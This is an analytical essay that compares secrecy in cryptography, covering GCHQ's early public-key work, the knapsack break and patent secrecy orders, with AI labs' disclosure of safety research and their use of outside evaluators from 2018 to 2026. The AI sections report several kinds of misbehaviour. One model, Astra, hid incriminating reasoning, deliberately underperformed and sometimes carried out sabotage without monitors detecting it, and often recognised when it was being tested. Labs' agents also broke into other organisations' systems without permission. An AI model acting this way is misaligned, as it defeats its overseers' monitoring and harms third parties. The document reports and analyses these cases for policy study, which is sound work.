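GCHQ took three years and ten months to get from Ellis's report to Cocks's scheme. The MIT researchers described RSA ten months after Diffie and Hellman presented the problem at the June 1976 conference, or about 16 months after the two began circulating their draft. This is only one comparison, and luck played a large part on both sides. But Cocks needed only an evening, so most of GCHQ's delay came before the right person heard of the problem. Publication put it in front of many such people at once.

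### What each side lacked

The table can't include ideas that the closed community apparently never had, such as digital signatures and Merkle and Hellman's knapsack scheme. Schneier adds ElGamal, a later system based on discrete logarithms, which the British didn't claim to have found first.

Adi Shamir showed at a conference in 1982 that the knapsack scheme was insecure. Cocks (2008) outlines the attack. In the earlier example, the receiver used the modulus 31 to disguise the secret list 2, 3, 7, 15 as 20, 30, 8, 26. Multiplying the disguised numbers by 28, modulo 31, recovers the secret list.

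Multiplying each public number by the fraction 28/31 gives

- 20 × 28/31 = 18 + 2/31
- 30 × 28/31 = 27 + 3/31
- 8 × 28/31 = 7 + 7/31
- 26 × 28/31 = 23 + 15/31

The secret list reappears in the fractional parts of the results. The first few secret numbers are very small compared with the modulus, so the first few results are just above whole numbers. Very few fractions produce such results for several public numbers at once, and Shamir used a known method to search for one.

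The attacker can read the message without learning 28 or 31, because a number close to 28/31 is enough. Suppose he finds 0.902. Multiplying the public numbers by it and dropping the whole-number parts leaves 0.04, 0.06, 0.216 and 0.452. Each is larger than the sum of the earlier ones, as in the secret list. Doing the same to the intercepted total of 56 leaves 0.512. This must include 0.452, since the other three add up to only 0.316. The remainder is 0.06, which is the second number, so the message is 0101.

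The knapsack problem is hard for arbitrary lists, but the disguised lists aren't arbitrary. Cocks concludes that a hard mathematical problem does not guarantee a secure system. Somebody found the weakness about five years after Merkle and Hellman first presented their system. Williamson had worried in 1976 that his own methods might have a similar flaw, and wrote that he needed help from "someone who knows more number theory than myself". Campbell points out that an academic in that position could have asked the best people in the world.

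Signatures were the more serious omission. In a December 1977 note quoted on Cryptography Stack Exchange, Ellis wrote that GCHQ was now considering applications of non-secret encryption. He added that many people feared "spoofing", in which an enemy poses as one of the parties, would make it unusable. The MIT researchers had published part of the answer that year. A trusted office can sign a statement, called a certificate, that a public key belongs to a particular person, and anyone can check the signature before using the key. Outsiders were describing certificates by 1978.

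The largest known gap in the open community's knowledge was differential cryptanalysis. Its researchers also lacked the habit of sharing unfinished work. Cocks told Chalkdust that academics don't stand up in a seminar with a half-baked idea they can't make work, whereas people at GCHQ want a solution and don't much care whose it is. Ellis's idea was half-baked, and his colleagues gave it far more attention than Merkle's teacher gave Merkle's.

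### Secrecy, cost and need

GCHQ's discovery led nowhere, which Campbell blames on secrecy. Diffie told Wayner that the agency never realised how important its discovery was. O'Reilly's textbook *Computer Security and Cryptography* goes further and claims that neither key distribution nor signatures would have been a natural problem for GCHQ's cryptographers. It is wrong about key distribution, which was the reason for Ellis's research, but probably right about signatures. Cocks says that hardly anyone outside governments used cryptography professionally at the time, and that he did not foresee where technology would go.

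Nobody used the methods in the 1970s because they required too much computation for the computers of the time, and publication didn't change that. The first commercial products came out about eight years after RSA did. If GCHQ had published Cocks's note in November 1973, outsiders would have had the mathematics about three and a half years earlier, but they would still have had to wait for faster computers. Products would probably have arrived only slightly sooner.

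Secrecy mattered more for uses that GCHQ hadn't thought of. Campbell gives the example of treaties limiting nuclear tests, which one side can verify by burying instruments on the other's territory. If the instruments digitally sign their readings, the host country can read everything they send but can't forge a reading. A leading American designer of such systems first learned of the idea from *Scientific American* and started work immediately, and by 1986 boxes using RSA were in the ground around the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. In the same article, Schneier asks whether British secrecy might have delayed the end of the Cold War. That seems unlikely, because the boxes took nine years to arrive even after RSA was public, and GCHQ had no signature scheme to reveal. But if Cocks's scheme had been published in 1973, a reader might well have seen that it could produce signatures, since Diffie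 was looking for a way to sign messages by 1975.

Outside researchers had wanted to understand the tables in DES since the mid-1970s, and they could test ideas on small versions of the cipher with ordinary computers, so neither lack of need nor cost explains why they took so long to find differential cryptanalysis. They lacked the knowledge that IBM and NSA had withheld. The delay in this case therefore comes closer to measuring the effect of secrecy alone, although outsiders might have found the attack sooner if more of them had been looking.

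### The Heilbronn Institute

Cocks eventually became GCHQ's chief mathematician. He didn't have time to keep up with academic research, as he had seen when he learned of RSA at lunch, and he wanted people at the agency who did. He first got GCHQ to sponsor research posts at British universities and later set up the Heilbronn Institute for Mathematical Research in Bristol, where academics spend half their time on projects that GCHQ directs. He wanted them to be able to do this work without giving up their university careers or their own research.

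An arrangement like this might have helped in the 1970s. Ellis's problem would have reached more number theorists before GCHQ happened to hire Cocks, and Williamson could have asked one of them about his doubts. The arrangement brings outside knowledge into GCHQ without requiring the agency to disclose anything. Cocks says GCHQ wouldn't keep a solution to the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem about prime numbers, to itself, because its secret work is "more about the applications". But non-secret encryption was also an application, built on published number theory, so GCHQ might well keep a similar discovery secret today.

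## What AI labs publish and withhold about safety, 2018 to 2026

Two organisations working on AI safety announced in 2018 that they expected to publish less of their research. One was OpenAI, then a young non-profit, which wrote a charter for developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI still published most of its research, but it expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future" and that sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important.

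Labs often can't separate research that makes AI systems safer from research that makes them more capable or easier to misuse, as the plan assumes they can. If a lab describes how a model got past its monitors, the description can help other researchers build better monitors, but it can also help people who want to evade them. An explanation of why a model misbehaves may also reveal to competitors how the lab trained it.

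### MIRI's private research

The other organisation was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley that worked on the theory of making very capable AI systems safe. MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside the institute unless someone decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety.

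MIRI worried that a better theory might also help people build more powerful AI, and it explained why with two examples from mathematics. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper bound, so that the user knows how large the error can be. It makes a calculation more trustworthy but no faster, and MIRI would have wanted to spread results like that widely. But the people who invented programs that recognise cats relied on probability theory, even though a programmer can build such a program without thinking much about the theory. MIRI couldn't tell in advance which of the two its own results would resemble, and it thought that finding out might take years.

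MIRI also had practical reasons for the policy. Its researchers reported that they thought more freely in closed meetings, where nobody had to work out whether an idea was dangerous before mentioning it. Explaining half-formed ideas to outsiders took time, and MIRI doubted that outsiders gained much from them. It admitted that the policy would make it harder to work with people elsewhere who cared about the same problems, and called this "a real cost".

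MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) quoted its executive director, Nate Soares, as saying that the project he had been most excited about had "largely failed". He didn't know whether to blame MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or the theory itself. Most of MIRI's other work was private too, and MIRI warned readers that its published work was unrepresentative.

Outsiders therefore know that the project failed but can't study the attempt. They can't help decide between Soares's three explanations, and they might repeat the attempt. Secrecy may not have caused the failure, since MIRI was also pessimistic about most of the ideas other researchers had published.

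### GPT-2 and the first test of the charter

OpenAI first acted on its charter in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a language model that could write fairly convincing text. OpenAI (2019) worried that people would use it to produce deceptive or abusive writing on a large scale, so it released only a much smaller version and withheld the full model, the training data and the training code. It quoted the charter's sentence about publishing less and called the decision an experiment that might turn out to be wrong. It knew that some researchers could build a similar model themselves, but expected that withholding GPT-2 would limit how many did so at first and give people time to discuss the consequences.

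In May OpenAI adopted what it called staged release. Solaiman et al. (2019) explain in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that the gaps between releases gave OpenAI time to analyse the risks and benefits of each larger version. Size is usually measured in parameters, the values a model adjusts as it learns. The first public version had 117 million parameters and the second had 345 million. OpenAI shared the two largest versions, with 762 million and 1.5 billion, only with partners who were studying the effects of language models.

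OpenAI released the largest version that November, along with what it and its partners had learned:

- People rated the text of the largest model 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, against 6.72 for the next largest and 6.07 for the one below that. The last step up in size had added little.
- Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained versions of GPT-2 to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies.
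- OpenAI's own detection program recognised about 95 percent of the largest model's text, which it thought was too unreliable to use alone.
- OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

OpenAI had done roughly what the charter described. It held back the model for nine months and published the safety research, including the detection program, although it recognised that people could use the program to make their text harder to detect. But other developers had released larger models since August, so by the end the delay gave very little protection.

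In *Our principles* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the fear about GPT-2 "a misplaced worry", though he credited it with leading OpenAI to release its systems gradually and learn from how people use them. The lack of known misuse is weak evidence that the worry was misplaced, because OpenAI admitted in 2019 that it couldn't be aware of every threat.

Altman's principles don't repeat the charter's sentence about sharing safety research. Euronews (2026) compared the two documents and concluded that OpenAI now cared less about AGI and more about getting its technology to many people. Altman promised to be open about changes to the company's operating principles but made no promise about its research, so OpenAI's newest principles give outsiders no specific commitment on publication to hold it to. The omission doesn't prove that OpenAI has abandoned the policy, and the company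 still publishes a good deal about safety.

### Google DeepMind's review of papers

Google DeepMind had long published its research, but in the spring of 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the lab had become much more cautious about doing so. According to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), the newspaper spoke to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, who described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy.

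According to a summary in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), Google DeepMind held "strategic" papers about generative AI for six months before releasing them, and researchers often had to persuade several staff members that a paper was worth publishing. One researcher doubted that Google would now release its 2017 papers on the transformer, the design behind most modern language models.

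These restrictions seem to have been mainly about competition, but they may have affected safety research too. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* says researchers told the newspaper that the company had held back work showing that Google's models performed worse than others, and work showing weaknesses in OpenAI's models.

This is some of the most direct testimony from staff about unpublished results that might bear on safety, but outsiders can check almost none of it because they can't identify the papers or read the reasons for withholding them. "Weaknesses" might mean that a model was easy to misuse, or only that it was bad at arithmetic. Seven sources make it likely that the rules had tightened, but they are too few to show how much safety research went unpublished as a result.

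At a 2024 summit co-hosted by Britain and South Korea, Google and other companies also publicly promised to report what their models could do, how they had assessed the risks, and whether outside bodies had taken part in the testing. Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) reports that Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 without a model card, the document that describes how a company built and tested a model. A simplified six-page version followed three weeks later, which would be a short delay for a scientific paper, but people were already using the model.

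### What outsiders cannot examine

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for withholding information that bears on safety: malicious people could use some of it, and some is commercially sensitive, such as information about training and computing power. An outsider who finds a gap in a report usually can't tell whether the information was withheld to protect the public or the company.

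OpenAI later gave a small number of outside evaluators access to some of its internal resources. Its list, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, is also a good inventory of what everyone else lacks:

- checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training;
- source code, and the data used for training and testing;
- the systems that monitor models at work;
- technical documentation;
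- conversations with the researchers and engineers who did the work.

AI labs have long disclosed little about their training data. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models grades companies on how much they disclose, and its *OpenAI Transparency Report* gave OpenAI a score of 0 for explaining how it acquires data. For two of its 2025 models, o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI had said only that the data came from the public internet, partners, users and people it employed to produce data.

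Outsiders also lack full access to the models' reasoning. Many current models write out intermediate steps, called the chain of thought, before answering. This text can reveal that a model is planning something it shouldn't. When METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI gave it the raw chain of thought and a version of the model called "railfree". METR (2026) did the work under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report. METR stated this at the top of the report, but readers couldn't know whether the approval requirement had changed anything.

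Computing power is the hardest thing for a lab to share. In 2019, OpenAI thought many others could already train a model as good as the second version of GPT-2. In 2026, few organisations can train one as good as a frontier model, so outsiders can't rebuild a frontier model to check what a lab says about it.

An exact count of the safety papers each lab publishes every year would be useful, but it wouldn't measure what the labs withhold. A lab that hired more people could publish more papers while also keeping a larger share of its results private. The count would also depend on the definition of safety research, which might or might not include a paper on making a model follow instructions. And labs now publish much of what they know about safety outside research papers, in documents such as system cards, which describe a model's tests and safeguards, and risk reports, which argue that its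 dangers are acceptable.

Someone who has read both the private and public versions is a better source of evidence. METR has done this several times, and lists reviews of Anthropic's risk reports from October 2025, March 2026 and May 2026. In the last of these, METR (2026) examined what Anthropic had written about the danger of models automating AI research. It published its original review and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report too. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), the reviewers had seen five passages missing from the public version, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

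METR also ran a wider exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, so that METR could assess whether AI agents working inside the companies might act against their developers' intentions. An agent is a program that uses a model to carry out tasks with little supervision. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted.

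This is reassuring about only one report on one kind of risk over one month, and it can't rule out important findings in records that METR never saw. But METR had no stake in the company's sales and had read some of what the company withheld, so it could say more convincingly than the company whether the omissions mattered.

### An unwelcome finding about Astra

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the most capable model it had made widely available. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists seven points about the model's safety. Most are improvements, such as better resistance to people who try to talk it into breaking its rules. The fifth is that Astra's monitorability had decreased, meaning people and programs reading its chain of thought were less able to detect misbehaviour.

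Astra had more control than GPT-5.6 Sol over what it wrote in its chain of thought and was less likely to include anything incriminating. When OpenAI's testers instructed it to evade the company's monitors, Astra could deliberately do badly in a test without the monitors detecting it. It could also sometimes carry out certain acts of sabotage undetected.

OpenAI cautioned that most of the evidence came from tests in which it had told Astra to evade monitoring. It had found no sign that Astra hid messages inside ordinary-looking text, so the model might be able to evade monitors only on tasks that need little reasoning. Astra also received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor in a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks from OpenAI's own programming work.

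If the monitors that raised the flags relied on the chain of thought, the lower number of flags in that last comparison could mean better behaviour or better concealment. In OpenAI's other tests, Astra also seemed to respect security limits more reliably, so concealment probably doesn't explain the whole difference. But nobody outside the company has the 54,000 tasks, so outsiders can't tell how much of the difference each explanation accounts for.

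The overview says only that monitorability "has decreased", but the longer system card reports a "substantial decrease", as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. According to Forkast, the card also reports that a monitor that looked only at Astra's actions did better than it had with GPT-5.6 Sol. The same article reports that when Astra was set to reason at length, Apollo Research, another evaluator, found signs in 41.1 percent of samples that the model knew it was being tested. This makes good behaviour in tests weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

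OpenAI deserves credit for publishing, on the day of release, a result that made its new product look worse. The news site The Information had already raised the subject in a report on Astra, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*. OpenAI wrote the same day as that report that it would use extra chain-of-thought monitoring, but it did not say plainly that monitorability had fallen until it published the system card. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had also helped write a 2025 paper that called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile", so staying silent later would have been awkward.

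The overview doesn't explain why monitorability fell. Reporters wrote that Astra used looped transformers, a design that sends information through the same parts of a model repeatedly, so that the model can do more of its calculation without writing anything down. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), several safety experts feared that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning at all. They didn't necessarily think the design had made Astra itself harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting organisation, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

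Outsiders could therefore debate the finding immediately, but they lacked the design details needed to find its cause. Two researchers, Tomek Korbak and Marcus Williams, also said publicly that the decline worried them, so outsiders knew that some people close to the work were not satisfied with the company's account.

OpenAI keeps a public list of changes to Astra's system card. On 22 September, OpenAI (2026) corrected the model's results on a set of health questions because it had set up the earlier test wrongly. It also noted that day that it had updated some of its tests of alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend. Because a system card can change after publication, anyone who quotes a number from it needs to check which version they have.

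### How quickly the public heard about the 2026 incidents

Several companies disclosed in 2026 that their AI agents had got into other organisations' computer systems without permission. The table gives the dates for four cases. The details on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, come from OpenAI's incident report of August 2026, and those on Anthropic come from an Anadolu Agency report of July 2026. "By" before a date means the company must have known when it made its statement, but may have known much earlier.

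| Incident | When it happened | When the company knew | When the public heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI's agents) | 11–13 July | 20 July | 16 July from Hugging Face; 26 August in OpenAI's full report |
| Australian Medicare portal | June | by September | September |
| Anthropic's test breaches | from April | by 30 July | 30 July |
| Google's test breaches | May | by September | September |

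Hugging Face announced the attack four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI then took just over five weeks to publish its full report, which isn't long for a technical investigation.

In the other three cases the public waited roughly three or four months. The dates in the table don't show whether the company was slow to notice the breach, which would suggest poor monitoring, or noticed it quickly and was slow to disclose it.

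The other three cases all began before the attack on Hugging Face, but the public heard about them only afterwards. ITPro describes the attack as setting off a wave of admissions. The companies may have searched their records after seeing what had happened to OpenAI, or decided that the news would come out anyway. Either way, outsiders learned some of this because a victim had made an incident public.

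The table can include only incidents that somebody disclosed. In November, California sued OpenAI, and its attorney general, Rob Bonta, said that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a "loss of control". This is one side's claim in a lawsuit, and the number depends on what his office counts as an incident. If the number is even roughly right, the best-known cases are a small sample of the total.

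### Evaluators inside the labs

OpenAI was already using outside testers before the incidents. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) argued that such testers could confirm the company's safety claims and find things it had missed. METR had also gone beyond reading documents when one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring agents and found several new vulnerabilities. But a lab could choose the subject and length of each evaluation, and the evaluators mostly saw what they knew to ask for.

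In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to place independent evaluators inside his company with access similar to employees'. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Later that month both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that includes working with outside auditors or evaluators.

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun to give a METR team this access. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that six METR employees would see much the same information as the company's own risk assessors. Anthropic's staff could share almost anything with them except user data, legal matters and the design of the company's models. METR would publish its findings. Anthropic could ask it to redact information in a few categories fixed in advance but could not stop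 publication.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with four organisations. The known arrangements at the two labs were:

| Lab and evaluator | What the evaluator examines | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, METR | Risk levels, incidents and company practices | Six people; limited redactions, no veto |
| OpenAI, Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; may publish the limits on its work |
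| OpenAI, Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and similar behaviour | Six weeks on site |
| OpenAI, Goodfire | Models while they are being trained | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but Goodfire will also publish |
| OpenAI, METR | Alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward | Two separate assessments |

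OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also sets out rules for resolving disputes, for conflicts of interest and for the time allowed before evaluators publish. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the six-week pilot as an initial exercise.

Critics thought OpenAI had delivered less than Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that the evaluators had very narrow access and that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo's team could talk freely only to people OpenAI had approved in advance. If anyone else approached them, they had to tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI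 answered that no standards existed yet for this kind of work, that evaluators could ask to speak to more people, and that it expected to deepen the arrangements over time.

The restriction on conversations matters because evaluators can request only documents they know or guess exist, and Von Arx pointed out that employees tell evaluators what they are missing. Employees will probably volunteer less if they must come to the company's attention before talking to an evaluator.

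Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of organisations and welcomed the programme, but he too thought it fell short of the September pledge. He noticed that OpenAI presented the programme as a way of keeping its commitments under the White House accord and didn't mention Altman's promise. The accord required less, so OpenAI could satisfy it without giving anyone the access an employee has.

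Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that OpenAI agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, which is an important concession. If OpenAI refuses Apollo a set of records, readers should at least be able to learn that Apollo lacked them. They still won't have the missing information, but they will be less likely to mistake a favourable report for a full inspection.

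By the end of November, both programmes were too new to judge by their results. Neither settled who should pay the evaluators. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that evaluators need a viable business model. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially, which rules out the most obvious source of money.

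### People who speak, and laws that require it

Employees know things that no evaluator has thought to ask about, but they take a risk by talking. OpenAI dismissed three people in October for breaking its rules on sensitive company information, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried the company would search their personal phones. OpenAI disputed the two men's account and said it remained committed to working with outside assessors.

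Outsiders can't settle this without seeing the messages, which OpenAI presumably wants to protect. The published exchange did not identify a safety result that the company was hiding. Even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals, they could discourage other employees from talking to evaluators, because people who are unsure what they may share tend to share less than they are allowed to.

Lawmakers have begun to make some disclosure compulsory. In its public policy agenda, OpenAI supports California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. It describes their aims as public reporting on safety incidents and on tests for catastrophic risks, protection for whistleblowers, and penalties for developers that fail in their duties. The New York act does not take effect until 1 January 2027, according to a legal summary that Mondaq published in April 2026. The evaluators who entered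 the labs in the autumn of 2026 did so with the companies' agreement, under contracts the companies had negotiated. In California's lawsuit, by contrast, a court can order OpenAI to hand over records without its consent.

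## How far the cryptography case predicts the AI one

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) showed that both sides of the 2019 debate over releasing GPT-2 took most of their examples from computer security. OpenAI called its gradual release "an experiment in responsible disclosure", using security researchers' term for telling a software company about a flaw before telling the public. Two master's students at Brown University built and published a copy of GPT-2 to show that withholding it was futile. One of them, Aaron Gokaslan, pointed out that security researchers often keep a flaw private for only about a month.

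Shevlane and Dafoe thought the comparison with AI was misleading. Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders, because a programmer can write a fix within weeks and send it to users over the internet. Some weaknesses can't be fixed this way. In 2003 Matt Blaze published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys, and locksmiths accused him of irresponsibility. The only complete remedy was to change the locks one by one and give up master keys, which are useful.

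They argued that many misuses of AI are more like the locks. Criminals had already used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone, and nobody can issue a fix that stops people from trusting a familiar voice. They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security more than it helped in "a significant fraction of cases", and more often than in computer security. They left out the other benefits of publication, such as faster scientific progress, so their conclusion isn't a case for secrecy in general.

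They judged a particular result by asking whether attackers would get hold of it anyway, whether attackers could use it, and whether defenders had an affordable countermeasure. They named cryptography as one of the more secretive sciences but didn't apply these questions to it. In GCHQ's case the answers depend on who counts as the attacker, because public-key cryptography protects banks but also protects the targets of an agency that reads other countries' messages. Safety research divides people less, since hardly anyone wants a model that deceives its own users.

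Shevlane and Dafoe also rejected a common excuse for publishing, that another group will soon publish the same thing. They wanted researchers to ask what they would like the whole field to decide. This rule is sensible when a field's members can agree on something, but GCHQ could not have used it to keep public-key cryptography secret, because the people at Stanford and MIT didn't know there was anything to agree about.

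In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom thought that openness about safety measures and an organisation's goals was probably good for people now and in the future. He considered openness about source code, scientific results and perhaps capabilities riskier, because it could bring competitors so close together that none of them could win while using a safety method that took extra time or reduced performance. He therefore favoured partial openness, which would let outsiders contribute to a project's safety work and supervise its plans. The evaluators who entered Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026 are a limited version of this. Bostrom's categories are hard to apply, though, because a single paper often contains both a safety method and clues about how to build a better model.

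### Thousands of secrecy orders

Public-key cryptography is a single case, and people know about it partly because outsiders rediscovered it. Any discoveries by GCHQ or NSA that nobody outside has matched may still be secret, so the short delays before outsiders rediscovered public-key cryptography may be unusual. A fairer sample would start from a list of secrets, whether or not anyone rediscovered them, and the US Patent Office has something close to such a list.

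*The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) studies secrecy orders in the Second World War, when the patent office issued them on more than 11,000 applications, about one in 25. It lifted most of the orders together on 30 November 1945. Of the cryptography applications filed between 1939 and 1945 that eventually became patents, 45 percent had received an order. Only nuclear reactions had a higher share.

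Gross measured how much people built on an invention by counting citations to its patent in later patents. He compared inventions kept secret for a long time with those kept secret briefly, rather than with inventions that were never secret, because officials had chosen important inventions for secrecy and these went on to receive more citations than usual. A secrecy order on an invention filed in 1940 could last five years, but an order on one filed in 1945 usually ended within months.

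Gross compared secret patents from firms that had no contract with the government's wartime research office. After he allowed for differences between fields and years, those filed in 1945 were nearly 15 percent more likely to ever be cited than those filed in 1940. The extra citations came from patents filed about three or four years later, and the difference then faded. Gross took this to mean that the secret ideas were not permanently lost, but that some work that would have built on them never happened.

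He found other costs as well:

- Firms that received orders on a large share of their applications tended to stop patenting in the fields concerned, and the effect was still visible in the late 1950s. It was strongest among small firms and firms without a government customer.
- New chemical terms from secret patents were almost entirely missing from Du Pont's product catalogues of 1944 and 1946. By 1949 they were no rarer than other new terms.

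The orders did keep secrets. New technical words from secret patents became more common in other patents and in books only from 1945.

The wartime office's own contractors showed no such loss of citations, and across all firms the effect was too small to detect. Contractors could get permission to discuss a secret invention with others, especially military suppliers. This may be why they lost fewer citations, which would fit Ellis's view that a closed community can work well if it is large enough. Gross couldn't see what happened during the war itself, because the Patent Office printed citations only from 1947. He also couldn't tell whether the orders reduced invention in the country as a whole.

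The best peacetime evidence comes from *Do patents enable disclosure?* (de Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri, 2024), a study of orders under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the law used to silence George Davida for two months. The study began with 2,542 patents filed between 1982 and 2000 that the patent office had kept secret and later released. Other inventors couldn't cite these patents while they were secret, so the study looked at citations to the older, public patents that secret applications usually cite. If publishing a secret invention would have inspired more work along the same line, the older patents it cites should receive fewer citations while it stays secret.

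The study matched 505 older patents cited by secret applications with 1,244 cited by ordinary ones. The two groups matched in field, filing year, whether the owner was American, and the number of citations before the secrecy order. The study used only orders that lasted more than three years, because an ordinary application took about two years to become public anyway.

| Average citations per older patent | Cited by a secret application | Cited by an ordinary application |
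|---|---|---|
| Before the order | 2.81 | 2.81 |
| While the order was in force | 2.33 | 3.72 |
| From the order until five years after release | 3.67 | 6.23 |

After adjusting for other differences, they estimated that secrecy reduced citations to each older patent by 1.35 while the order was in force. They described this as a reduction of about 40 percent, using the average for both groups together as the base. Using the ordinary group's average of 3.72 instead gives 36 percent, and another of their statistical models gave 29 percent. The reduction is large on any of these figures, and it didn't reverse after the patents were released.

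They tested two other explanations. One was that secret applications cite older patents, which were already likely to attract fewer citations, but orders that lasted under a year, which delayed nothing, had no detectable effect. The other was that defence companies kept inventing but stopped applying for patents, but citations also fell among firms with no defence research contracts, and by a larger proportion.

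De Rassenfosse and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to voluntary secrecy, the kind AI labs practise. An inventor under a secrecy order often can't sell the invention, while a lab can use a secret method in all its products. The researchers also couldn't tell how much of the loss came from the missing patent document and how much from the inventor's silence. Their study and Gross's support the modest generalisation that people build less on what they can't read, but they can't show whether the lags in cryptography were typical, because neither counted how often somebody else independently made the secret invention.

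### Why a lab is not GCHQ

GCHQ and NSA meant to publish nothing about their research. Frontier labs publish much of their safety work, including, with Astra, a result that made a new product look worse. Outsiders don't need to rediscover what a lab has already published, so the rediscovery lags seen in cryptography matter only for the work that labs withhold, and nobody outside knows how much that is.

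AI researchers can also take ideas to a new employer, whereas Williamson couldn't have taken his key exchange to a job at Stanford. Bostrom considered the movement of staff and interns an important way for ideas to spread. He also observed that researchers prefer employers who let them publish, because papers build a reputation, and that the most talented young researchers have the most to gain from this. A lab that hid everything would have trouble hiring them. But Bostrom was writing when most leading developers were still fairly open, and Google DeepMind's stricter rules of 2025 suggest that the pressure to let researchers publish has limits.

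A lab can restrict the research only of its employees and of people who sign a contract with it, such as evaluators. NSA could get the Patent Office to silence Davida, who had never worked for it. Governments can still issue such secrecy orders. According to Gross, the Patent Office issued 1,171 of them between 2005 and 2015, about one for every 5,000 applications. He warns that a crisis makes wider use of the orders more likely. If a government came to see AI as such a crisis, it could impose them on outside researchers, as happened to Davida.

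The most important difference is that a safety method usually becomes more valuable when others learn of it, whereas a codebreaking method can become worthless if the target finds out and changes its codes. Every lab that adopts a safety method has safer models, and the original lab loses no protection. Ellis's argument for secrecy therefore doesn't apply to most safety research. It didn't fit public-key cryptography well either, since publishing the method would have exposed no British messages.

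Some safety methods do resemble codebreaking, however. Grover, a model that researchers at the University of Washington built to write fake news, came with a program for detecting such articles. When the researchers used the program to discard the articles it recognised, the remaining ones were harder to detect unless the researchers retrained the program on many of them. An attacker who had the program could filter articles the same way. Shevlane and Dafoe saw this as a reason not to give detectors away.

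A model can also defeat a test without a human attacker, by recognising that it is being tested, as Astra sometimes seemed to do. Labs train models partly on public internet text, so a published test may end up in the next model's training data.

Cryptographers solved a similar problem by publishing the cipher and keeping only the key secret. A lab could likewise publish how a test works, keep the questions private, and write new ones if they leak. This wouldn't help if a model learned to recognise the general style of the test. The comparison still suggests that a lab has a good reason to withhold test questions or the exact blind spots of a monitor, but a much weaker reason to withhold the fact that a monitor has become less reliable.

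### Six predictions

The predictions in this table are inferences from the history of cryptography, not findings about AI.

| Prediction | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders rediscover what needs only thought and a public problem, but not what needs access | Outside papers match labs' unpublished ideas within a few years, but not their findings about how training shaped their own models | Outsiders correctly explain a frontier model's behaviour from public information alone |
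| Insiders underrate outsiders | Lab documents dismiss outside work that later proves right | Lab documents correctly predict what outsiders will find and when |
| Insiders leave ideas unused when their own organisation sees no need | Old lab files describe safety methods that other people later invented and used | Evaluators search the files and find few useful ideas that nobody tried or published |
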